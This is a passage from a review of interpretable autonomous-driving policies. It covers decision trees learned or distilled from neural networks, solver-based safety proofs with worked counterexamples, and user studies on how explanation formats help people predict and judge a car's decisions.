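Longer formulas didn't always help. When each leaf could use every input, the lane-keeping return rose to 476.6, close to the large network's. On the figure-8, the return fell to 994.1, and the tree grew to 509 parameters.

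The tasks are a weak test of collision avoidance in ordinary traffic. Three of them mainly test how well the policy keeps traffic flowing, and the results are given as returns, not crash rates. On the rings and the figure-8, the policy also receives the position and speed of every vehicle, including those on the far side of the loop. Paleja and colleagues later trained trees in simulation on the lane layouts of two real highways, I-94 in Michigan and I-280 in California, and report that the trees drove safely and obeyed traffic regulations. They also demonstrated the method with 14 robot cars.

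### Rules learned from an expert's examples

Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2024), in *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving*, used learned rules on public roads. Their program learns from examples in which an expert gives the right decision for a scene, rather than through reinforcement learning.

The rules are used to choose among seven manoeuvres: emergency stop, stop, yield, decelerate to a halt, pass an obstacle, follow the leader, and track a speed. Under one rule, if the car is approaching an intersection and the road has a stop line, it decelerates to a halt at the stop line.

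The rules have no fixed order, so several can apply at once. The program's first layer collects the manoeuvres that the matching rules propose and keeps the most conservative. The second layer uses further rules to settle the details. For instance, if the car has to stop and no rule specifies a stop line, it stops at the end of the lane.

Two invented rules show how this would work in the highway scene:

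- IF true THEN track speed
- IF own speed ≥ leader's speed THEN follow leader

The first rule always applies, so it serves as a default. When the car is traveling at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s, the second rule applies too. If the designers rank following as more conservative than tracking a speed, the car follows the leader.

This design can fail when the sensors miss a vehicle. The leader's speed is then undefined, and the program treats any "greater than" or "less than" comparison with an undefined value as false. The second rule therefore doesn't apply, and the car continues at its set speed. Choosing the most conservative manoeuvre doesn't help if the rule for that manoeuvre never applies. Engineers could add a rule for poor visibility, but the program would need some sign that its information is incomplete.

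In Bouchard and colleagues' method, people define the objects, properties and manoeuvres, and the algorithm builds rules from these instead of learning the structure of the problem itself. When the car makes a wrong decision, an expert can add an example and the algorithm updates the rules. This makes the rule base easier to maintain than a large state machine.

The test vehicle drove 110 km in a busy urban area, and the planner could make up to 300 decisions per second. Bouchard and colleagues report a level of autonomy of 98%, similar to that of a well-known deep-learning system, but acknowledge that the two systems had different tasks and conditions. The drive shows that a learned rule base can run on real sensor data in city traffic, but it is far too short to estimate a collision rate.

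One difficulty with learning rules from examples is that the same behaviour can fit more than one set of rules, as *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out. Suppose an expert always keeps 60 m behind the car ahead at 30 m/s. "Keep 60 m" and "keep two seconds" both fit, but at 15 m/s the first rule still requires 60 m and the second only 30 m. A program can tell the two rules apart only if the examples include different speeds.

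### Direct learning or distillation?

Training is usually harder without a neural network because it has to find the structure of the rules and the numbers in them together. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning* notes that finding the structure typically means choosing among separate options, while the numbers are adjusted continuously. Each method in this section narrows the search. Likmeta and colleagues fix the rules and learn only the numbers, Paleja and colleagues fix the tree's shape, and Bouchard and colleagues supply the concepts and the right answers.

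Distillation splits the work into two stages. A network first learns to drive, and a tree then learns to copy the action the network chooses in each state. An engineer who wants a smaller tree can keep the same network and repeat only the second stage. However, the network may drive in a way that no small tree can reproduce.

Paleja and colleagues also object that a distilled tree may misrepresent the network's decisions, but this matters only if the network keeps driving the car.

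Distillation and direct learning both depend on inputs that people have chosen, but a missing input affects them differently. Suppose a network detects brake lights and follows the leader at 40 m because it can respond early. A distilled tree that receives only gaps and speeds may copy the 40 m gap without the warning that made it safe. A tree trained directly on the reward with the same inputs learns to keep a longer gap if it collides often enough in training. This tree is slower, but its behavior suits the information it has. To get a similar result from distillation, the developer would have to train the network on those limited inputs too.

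The form of the rules can also be too narrow. The lane-change rule with θ₁ and θ₂ has no action for slowing down to let another car merge, so no choice of thresholds will produce that behaviour. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly argues that if the rules guiding a network's training are too restrictive, the policy may never find the best strategy.

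Trees are more flexible. Paleja and colleagues prove that control trees can approximate any continuous policy as closely as desired. But the proof doesn't limit the number of leaves, and a tree with thousands of leaves is no longer readable.

A developer who learns rules directly may not notice that the rules are too limited to express good driving, because a low return could also mean that training failed to find the right numbers for them. Training an ordinary network on the same inputs helps to tell these causes apart, because its return shows what is achievable. Engineers may therefore want a network even when they don't intend to copy it into rules.

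Another option is to make only the upper level of the policy readable. In *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving* (2021), a structured program chooses the next driving task and calls a reinforcement-learning agent to carry it out. An engineer can read the program to see why the car began to change lanes, but the agent's steering and acceleration are as hard to interpret as those of any other learned policy, unless the agent is a small decision tree.

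## Can learned rules be proved safe?

A safety proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, including those that never occurred in test drives. Decision trees are easier to prove safe than neural networks because each path through a tree is a short list of inequalities that must all hold, such as "gap below 50 m and left lane free", followed by an action.

A typical network passes its inputs through many small units that can each be on or off. Every combination gives a different formula for the output, and 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, while a decision tree with 16 leaves has only 16 cases.

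### Searching for a collision with a solver

To check a tree, engineers write four things as formulas: the permitted starting states, the tree, the equations of motion, and the definition of a collision. They join them into one statement:

start(s₀) ∧ s₁ = f(s₀, tree(s₀)) ∧ … ∧ s_T = f(s_T−1, tree(s_T−1)) ∧ (crash(s₁) ∨ … ∨ crash(s_T))

Here s₀ to s_T are the states at successive decisions, f gives the next state, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The statement describes a drive that starts in a permitted state, follows the tree and ends in a crash within T steps. How hard the leader brakes at each step can be another unknown, within stated limits.

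An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for numbers that make the whole statement true. If it finds some, they describe a specific drive that ends in a collision, called a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the tree is safe for T steps within the model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which applies the method to ground movement in earthquakes, gives a simple example. For the conditions x₁ + x₂ > 10 and x₁ < 0, a solver may return x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 12. With linear formulas like these, the solver always finishes eventually.

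The equations for a car are often linear in this sense. If each car's acceleration stays constant for half a second, the new gap is the old gap plus 0.5 times the difference in speed plus 0.125 times the difference in acceleration.

The statement contains a copy of the policy for every step, so it grows with T. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes an alternative: calculating the reachable states a few steps at a time. Each calculation is smaller, but errors build up from one to the next, and the final set may include states the system can't reach.

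### A counterexample in the highway scene

Consider a tree with one test: keep speed if the gap is at least 60 m, otherwise brake at 6 m/s². It decides every 0.5 seconds. The controlled car drives at 30 m/s, and the leader, at 25 m/s, starts to brake at 8 m/s². A solver could return a starting gap of 63.6 m:

| Time | Gap | Leader's speed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 63.6 m | 25 m/s | keep speed |
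| 0.5 s | 60.1 m | 21 m/s | keep speed |
| 1.0 s | 54.6 m | 17 m/s | brake |

By then the controlled car has covered 30 m and needs another 75 m to stop, for a total of 105 m. The leader stops at 63.6 + 39.1 = 102.7 m, so the controlled car hits it at about 5 m/s.

The wrong decision comes at 0.5 seconds. A gap of 60.1 m is long enough to keep speed for one more interval behind a car doing 25 m/s, but not behind one that has already slowed to 21 m/s. The tree can't tell these cases apart because it tests only the gap. Under the same conditions, other starting gaps give these results:

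| Starting gap | Result |
|---|---|
| 60 to 63.5 m | stops in time |
| 63.5 to 65.9 m | collision |
| 65.9 to 69 m | stops in time |
| 69 m or more | collision |

An engineer who tested only 62 m and 68 m would find nothing wrong. The last row includes the usual gap of 70 m. At longer distances, the gap falls below 60 m only after the leader has slowed down a lot or stopped, which is too late for a car that needs 75 m to stop.

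A better rule keeps speed only if the car could still stop behind the leader after another half-second:

gap + v_f² / 16 ≥ 0.5 · v_r + v_r² / 12

v_f and v_r are the speeds of the front and rear cars. Starting from 63.6 m, the car now brakes at 0.5 seconds and stops after 90 m. If the car can stop in time at the start, the rule is also safe for any number of steps, by the same inductive argument as the runtime checks with fail-safe manoeuvres.

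The highway trees in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use a similar test, which compares the gap with the distance the car needs to slow to the leader's speed. In the highway scene, slowing from 30 to 25 m/s at 6 m/s² takes about 23 m. A gap of that length is enough if the leader holds its speed, but if the leader brakes fully, the car needs 36 m even when it brakes at once. Even with this test, the tree has almost 70 nodes, because the car sometimes has room to move into the right lane and brake there. A further test for such cases would make the tree much smaller, but someone with detailed knowledge of the task would have to write it.

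### What the VIPER trees could prove

Bastani and colleagues used a solver on a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom edge. Their 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that it would never lose, they had to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies to every later bounce.

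The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the side of the box, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could repair this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network didn't fail in this situation, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it failed in others.

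Their proof for cart-pole is much weaker. It took 1.5 seconds and covered a tree with a single test, but it holds only for a linear approximation of the pole's motion and only for the first ten steps, which last a fifth of a second in the standard simulator.

The 60 m rule shows how a check with a short horizon can miss a collision. Ten decisions cover five seconds. From a starting gap of 63.6 m, the controlled car is still 0.7 m behind the leader after five seconds and hits it about 0.1 seconds later. A ten-step check that allowed starting gaps of 60 to 66 m, with the same braking by the leader, would find no collision.

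Bastani and colleagues also tested robustness, which means that small changes in the inputs don't change the action. The test needs no equations of motion. For the 769-node tree that plays the full version of Pong, a program calculated the largest harmless change in under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and produced no answer for the fifth after an hour. Its measurements were also less precise.

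A robust decision can still be wrong. At a gap of 69.9 m, the 60 m rule keeps the car at its current speed, and a measurement error of almost 10 m wouldn't change that decision. But the car is already on course for a collision if the leader brakes.

Similarly, in the cart-pole experiments, a tree and its teacher network both earned the full reward, but neither was stable, because they kept the pole up without making it settle upright. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to distil a new one from a conventional controller designed for stability. Using a more accurate approximation of the motion, they proved that this tree makes the pole settle from any state close enough to upright.

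### SafeVIPER: a proof for overtaking

Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, applied this approach to driving at the research institute Fraunhofer IIS. The controlled car has to overtake several vehicles, for example on a motorway. The car ahead may be faster than the vehicle in front of it and pull out to overtake as well, so the policy has to find the right moment to change lanes. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *AI framework for autonomous systems*, the method, SafeVIPER, has three steps:

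1. A network learns to overtake through constrained reinforcement learning, which makes it keep a safe distance from other vehicles.
2. A version of VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, with three extensions that make the extraction safer.
3. A program translates the tree, the motion of the vehicles and the definition of an accident into logical formulas. If a solver finds no values for which the tree leads to an accident, the tree is safe within the model.

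Schmidt and colleagues report that the tree was safer than the network, even though the network had also been trained for safety. This is surprising because copying a policy usually adds mistakes. The extraction step included safety measures that the network's training did not, so the result doesn't show that trees are safer in general, but it does show that readable rules can be extracted without a loss of safety.

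The solver then proved that the tree avoids every accident, but only for linearised dynamics. Linearising replaces a curved relationship with a straight line that fits well near one point. For example, a car braking at 6 m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs v² / 12 metres to stop, which is 52.1 m at 25 m/s. A straight line fitted at that speed gives 72.9 m at 30 m/s, while the true distance is 75 m, so a proof based on the line could accept a gap that is 2 m too short. At 35 m/s, the error is more than 8 m.

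Schmidt and colleagues' proof therefore applies to a simplified car. It would extend to a more realistic model if it also allowed for the approximation's largest possible error. Bastani and colleagues suggest doing this for cart-pole by bounding the true curve with one set of straight lines above it and another below.

### Collisions between two time steps

A model that checks for collisions only at each decision can miss one that happens in between. If decisions are half a second apart, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 15 m between checks. A 4.5 m long car that is 7 m from a crossing cyclist at one check has completely passed the cyclist's path by the next, so the model records no overlap even though the car drove through the point where the cyclist was crossing.

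Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, developed a method that covers the time between decisions. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states and repeats three steps:

1. The program passes the set down the tree. If all its states give the same answer to a test, the whole set follows that branch. Otherwise the program cuts the set in two.
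2. For each piece, it calculates an enclosure, which contains every state the system could pass through before the next decision.
3. It checks whether any enclosure touches an unsafe state, then continues with the states at the end of the interval.

The enclosures are slightly too large, so the method may fail to prove that a safe tree is safe, but it never proves an unsafe one safe. For cart-pole, the analysis also showed that after some time the system only returned to states already covered, which extends the proof from a limited period to unlimited time.

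The test policies were trees distilled from networks for four control tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor following a path | 177 | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 s |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 7 and 9 | 101 and 113 s |
| Mountain Car | 9 | 7 s |

The paper's text gives longer times for some of these, such as 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor. That is still faster than an earlier proof for a network on the same task, which had to divide the starting states into 16 parts and took 10 to 59 minutes on each.

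Trees also have the disadvantage that their actions can change abruptly. A tree may brake at 59.9 m and keep speed at 60.1 m, whereas a network usually takes similar actions in similar states. Whenever a set of states crosses such a threshold, the program has to split the set and follow each part separately. With 16 leaves and ten decisions, there could be 16¹⁰ parts, or about a trillion. Most never arise, and in Schilling and colleagues' experience the number of crossings matters more than the size of the tree. They could not verify a harder version of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down.

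They also prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Even with the simplest equations of motion, no program can decide for every tree whether it stays safe forever. A program can always decide whether a tree stays safe for a limited time, but the computation needed may grow enormously with the size of the problem.

### Longer proofs and automatic repair

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked trees over 200 cart-pole steps instead of ten. They distilled 21 trees with VIPER, and none passed. They also found actual failures in 20 of them by simulating 100 million starting states.

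One of these trees had a nearly perfect average reward and failed from only 12 of the 100 million states. A test of 1,000 random drives would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure. The tree also passed the ten-step check, which shows that a ten-step proof establishes little about the rest of a drive. The result doesn't contradict Bastani and colleagues' proof, because these trees were newly trained.

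When a proof fails, VESPA uses the counterexamples to retrain the tree. It starts about half of the training runs several steps before the failure, because at the moment of failure it is too late to save the pole. After each round it checks the tree again. For the 60 m rule, this would mean many extra training drives with starting gaps of 64 to 65 m or above 69 m.

The researchers tested the repair on trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. As a control, they retrained the same trees from ordinary starting states.

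| | Before | Control | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Mountain Car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

Ordinary retraining accounted for most of the improvement, but the counterexamples made it faster. On cart-pole, the repaired trees took two rounds to match the control group's result after ten. Their average reward also dropped more, from 496 to 423, compared with 477 for the control group. No cart-pole tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. The Mountain Car proof shows that the car always reaches the hilltop in time, not that it avoids collisions.

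Other researchers are extending such proofs to ensembles, which add up the outputs of several trees. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* groups states by which true-or-false conditions they meet, then uses a solver made for tree ensembles to check which groups the policy can reach. Ensembles can be more capable than a single tree, but a person can't follow one path to see why the policy chose an action.

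### What the proofs leave out

Like the guarantees from runtime checks, a safety proof for a driving policy's decision tree holds only for the traffic in its model. Each added vehicle brings more variables, and König and colleagues ran out of memory with only four vehicles.

The tree in a real car also receives measurements instead of true values. Suppose the sensors overestimate every gap by 1 m and the true starting gap is 62.7 m. With correct measurements, a car following the 60 m rule would brake after half a second and stop in time. With the error, the measured gap at that moment is 60.2 m, so the car keeps its speed again and hits the leader. An engineer can include such errors by letting the measured gap differ from the true one by up to a stated amount.

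The proof also depends on the assumed braking rate. Runtime checks do too, but they can use new measurements during the drive. A proof completed before the drive has to cover weaker brakes in advance.

A car that stands still passes the collision check, so Schilling and colleagues require their policies to reach a goal as well as avoid unsafe states. For a driving policy, engineers would have to decide how much progress to require in dense traffic, where waiting may be the right choice.

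Finally, a proof about the tree doesn't cover the original network, so it offers no guarantee if the network still drives the car.

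## Do the rules help people understand the car?

Suppose the controlled car in the highway scene brakes at a gap of 48 m, and an engineer wants to know why. If a decision tree controls the car, the path through the tree is the complete explanation: the gap was below 50 m and the left lane was occupied. If a network controls the car and a distilled tree only explains it, the conditions on the tree's path may not be why the network braked, and the tree may even output a different action. The engineer can avoid this by having the tree control the car, but then the car drives only as well as the tree does.

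### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use readable models from the start. An explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

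Even full agreement doesn't show that the explanation gives the right reason. Suppose the network brakes when the gap is closing faster than 3 m/s, and the controlled car travels at 30 m/s in all the recorded drives. A tree that brakes when the leader is slower than 27 m/s then copies every decision correctly. But if both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the tree brakes and the network doesn't. Rudin describes a similar problem with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a model that approximated its scores using race, among other things, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS may have used instead. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

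Rudin calls it a myth that readable models perform worse, at least for data with meaningful inputs. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. A model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Driving is harder in one respect, because each mistake changes the situation in which the car makes its next decision.

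Paleja and colleagues provide some evidence from simulated driving. They trained their control trees and ordinary networks to join a stretch of the I-94 highway, cross it and leave at the last exit. The table gives the average return and the total number of incidents in ten test drives. None of the network or tree sizes left out of the table had a higher return.

| Driver | Parameters | Return | Collisions | Hard braking | Unsafe lane changes |
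|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves | 23 | 899.7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, one input per formula | 33 | 858.6 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, two inputs per formula | 49 | 910.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small network | 46 | 907.1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The best tree matched the networks, so a readable policy can drive as well as a network when its inputs are distances and speeds. But the other four trees that Paleja and colleagues tested made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes. Ten drives are also too few to rule out rare crashes. The simulator prevents contact between cars, so the researchers counted any braking above 10 m/s² as a collision.

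Rudin's argument is weaker for camera images. She accepts that deep learning performs much better on them and that readability is harder to define, but she expects developers can build some readability into the models.

### The defence of after-the-fact explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model can give real understanding if its users know where it departs from the model. The paper accepts that such an explanation must be partly false, since a complete one would be as opaque as the model. Scientists also learn from simplified models. For example, the formula for stopping distance assumes constant braking, which no real car achieves, but engineers still find it useful because they know its limits.

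A car could partly meet this condition by running the tree alongside the network and withholding the tree's rule whenever the two choose different actions. This would miss cases where they choose the same action for different reasons. To find those, engineers could change one input at a time in simulation, such as the controlled car's speed, and check whether the tree and the network respond the same way.

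Critics doubt that after-the-fact explanations give any real understanding. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the criticism that they are "mere rationalisations" made to satisfy users. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that they can give a weak form of understanding by showing how things in the model are connected, but can't establish how the model reached a decision.

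The weak form may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a network generally brakes earlier behind lorries, but it isn't for an investigator who has to find out why the car braked just before a particular crash.

### Can people predict what the car will do?

A faithful rule doesn't help people who can't understand it. Researchers test whether people understand a rule by asking them to predict what the policy will do.

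Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to calculate a policy's output by hand from a list of inputs. Each person did three calculations with a control tree, three with the same tree written out as a paragraph, and three with a neural network. Every calculation had two answers, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes.

People calculated the tree's output more accurately than the network's. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures. People were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the participants got tired or that the first questions were easier. A picture of the traffic didn't significantly improve the ratings.

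A tree should beat a network fairly easily on this task, because following a few yes-or-no tests takes much less arithmetic than calculating a network's output. Nobody could do the exercise with the 71,426 parameters of the large I-94 network. The task also gave people the inputs as numbers, whereas a passenger sees traffic.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, used a more realistic task. Their 231 online participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. After each of four eight-second clips, they picked the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. They then answered the same questions again with an explanation of the car's policy in one of four formats:

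- a decision tree
- a text generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified text with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Each participant received a score for how much their predictions improved:

score = Σ (c · δ) after − Σ (c · δ) before

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Suppose that before the explanation, someone is right twice with confidence 0.6 and wrong twice with confidence 0.4, which gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Afterwards they are right three times with confidence 0.8 and wrong once with confidence 0.2, which gives 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2. Their score is the difference, 1.8, on a scale from −8 to +8.

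The tree helped most. According to the statistical model, people with the tree answered between 1.1 and 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with either text. Scores with the tree were about 2.5 points higher than with the simplified text, and scores with the program were about 1.4 points higher. No group answered the questions a second time without an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from practice, but this doesn't affect the comparison between formats.

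The tree's advantage depended on experience with computer science. Its lead over the simplified text was about 2.2 points smaller for people with little experience. If these estimates add up, the lead falls from 2.5 points to about 0.4 for this group. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience, and most car passengers probably have none.

People can also predict what a policy will do without being able to judge it. Anyone can follow the earlier rule of braking only when the gap is below 60 m, but few people would notice that it can lead to a collision. Researchers could test whether readable rules help people find such faults by giving participants policies with known errors and counting how many they find.

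### Liking an explanation and using it well

Participants in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, although the tree had helped them more. They found the program the hardest to use, and one called it "functionally useless". Trust in the car didn't differ significantly between the formats.

Before the questions, half of the videos showed the car reaching the finish line and half showed it crashing. People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude, but seeing it didn't affect how well they used the explanation.

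In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At every junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a feature-importance map, which highlights the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognise these by a feature of the explanation, such as a reference to the weather.

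In the first study, with 30 people, each format had a different advantage:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference | sentences first, maps second, trees last |
| Wrong advice accepted | less with sentences than with maps |
| Time to decide | longest with trees |
| Several mistakes in a row | fewest with trees |

Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree helps people see why their last decision was wrong. But reading it takes time. In the highway scene, the gap shrinks from 70 m to 20 m if someone studies a tree for ten seconds while the car keeps its speed. Trees therefore seem better suited to an engineer reviewing a drive afterwards than to a passenger who has to react.

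People did not perform best with the format they preferred. In a second study, of 60 people, Silva and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the format automatically. One system gave people the formats they liked. Another also predicted when someone was about to take a wrong turn, and then favoured the formats with which that person had made fewer mistakes. People accepted less wrong advice and took fewer unnecessary steps with the second system, although they gave the first one better feedback while driving. The second system did not do significantly better than using sentences throughout. The study made four such comparisons, so each involved only about 15 people if the groups were equal.

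The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and the assistant found its routes with an ordinary search program. The study therefore tested how people use different explanation formats, not whether they can understand rules taken from a learned driving policy.

Some studies measure only people's opinions. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), participants rated automatically generated and human-written explanations of driving decisions, and the study also examined trust in automated cars. Such ratings can show whether an explanation sounds convincing, but Tambwekar and Gombolay's results show they are a poor substitute for testing what people can do with it.

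### Explaining the shield instead of the policy

A passenger may care less about why the car chose a manoeuvre than about why it didn't choose a dangerous one. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, addresses this by explaining the shield, the precomputed table of allowed actions, and leaving the network as it is. The explanation has three levels:

1. **How risky is the situation?** A decision tree sorts every state into one of four groups. In a safe state, all actions are within the permitted risk. In a critical state, only some are. In a dangerous state, none are, although nothing has gone wrong yet. In an unsafe state, the car has already broken the safety requirement.
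2. **Which actions are allowed?** For each group of critical states at the end of a path in the first tree, another tree shows which actions the shield allows. For dangerous states, it shows which action is the least risky.
3. **What would a blocked action lead to?** A third tree shows possible futures after that action, assuming that the car behaves as safely as possible from then on. The program adds the most likely paths to a violation until their total probability exceeds the permitted risk.

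With the small shield for stopped traffic described earlier, a passenger might ask why a car travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m of free road can't keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical, because there is less than 120 m of free road but braking is still safe. The next tree shows that only braking is allowed at 40 m or less. The last tree shows that if the car kept its speed for two seconds, it would reach the end of the free road at 20 m/s and hit the traffic ahead even if it then braked.

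The researchers tested the method in highway-env, with a shield that keeps 20 m between cars and permits no risk. The number of lanes varied, and the controlled car could change its speed in some versions. The table compares the number of shield entries with the number of tree nodes.

| Highway | Shield entries | Shield as one tree | First level | Second level (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
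| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

For the last case, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, with the almost 70 nodes mentioned earlier at the first level and an average of 36 at the second. A single tree can also be much larger than the average. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes and the others are small.

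The researchers measured explainability by tree size and left a study with people for later. Size is an uncertain measure because someone who asks about one decision reads a single path, not the whole tree. If the trees were balanced, a path through the 555-node tree would have about eight tests. A path through the 57-node tree would have about five, followed by four or five more in a typical second-level tree. The two levels together would be no shorter to read than the single tree, though they would split the answer into two simpler questions. The smaller trees more clearly help an engineer who wants to check all the rules.

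People wrote many of the trees' tests by hand, such as whether the controlled car is next to another vehicle or how much distance would remain if it accelerated. The researchers plan to generate such tests automatically and to explore whether generative AI can make the explanations understandable to non-specialists.

Rudin's objection about imperfect copies doesn't apply to the first-level tree, because the tree classifies every state in the model correctly. But if the shield allows both keeping speed and changing lanes, none of the three levels shows why the network chose to change lanes.

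### Separate estimates of risk and benefit

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, offer a partial view of the policy's own decision without turning it into rules. In an ordinary Q-value, a low number can mean that an action is slow or that it is dangerous. Their method, SafeDQN, trains one network to estimate the expected reward Q and another to estimate the risk of a collision, Q_C. The car chooses the action with the highest value of

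Q(s, a) − λ · Q_C(s, a)

where λ sets how much the risk counts. The paper prints a plus sign, but collisions have a positive cost, so the risk has to be subtracted. During training, λ rises when the car crashes more often than a set limit and falls when it crashes less often. Here are invented values for the highway scene, with λ at 100:

| Action | Expected reward | Risk | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
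| Change left | 9.4 | 0.02 | 7.4 |
| Keep speed | 9.1 | 0.001 | 9.0 |
| Brake | 8.45 | 0 | 8.45 |

An engineer can see that the car would have changed lanes based on reward alone, and that the risk estimate changed the decision. The numbers don't show why the network's risk estimate for the lane change is high.

These estimates help only if they are accurate. Schmidt and colleagues tested SafeDQN on six simulated road layouts. They flagged an action as high-risk if its estimate was above a threshold, then checked whether a collision followed immediately. On a plain highway, they flagged 86% of the actions that led straight to a collision, but only 21% of the flagged actions led straight to one. The car also crashed in 18% of the test drives there, while the best results on the other five layouts had no crashes.

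On four of those five layouts, a collision immediately followed at least 97% of the flagged actions. Nearly all of these warnings therefore came only one step before a crash, which may limit their use to a passenger. This measure would have counted a correct warning five seconds earlier as a false alarm.

Schmidt and colleagues also calculated how much each nearby vehicle influenced the risk estimate and coloured the vehicles accordingly. Many of the trained policies sensibly gave the most weight to close vehicles that might cross the car's path. But both networks were sensitive to small changes in their inputs, which the researchers say could cause wrong decisions.

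Rudin objects to similar maps for images because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. A car shown in a bright colour may have raised the risk estimate because it was close or fast, or because of an error in the network. Schmidt and colleagues did not test their display with people. In Silva and colleagues' first study, people accepted more wrong advice when it came with feature-importance maps than when it came with sentences.
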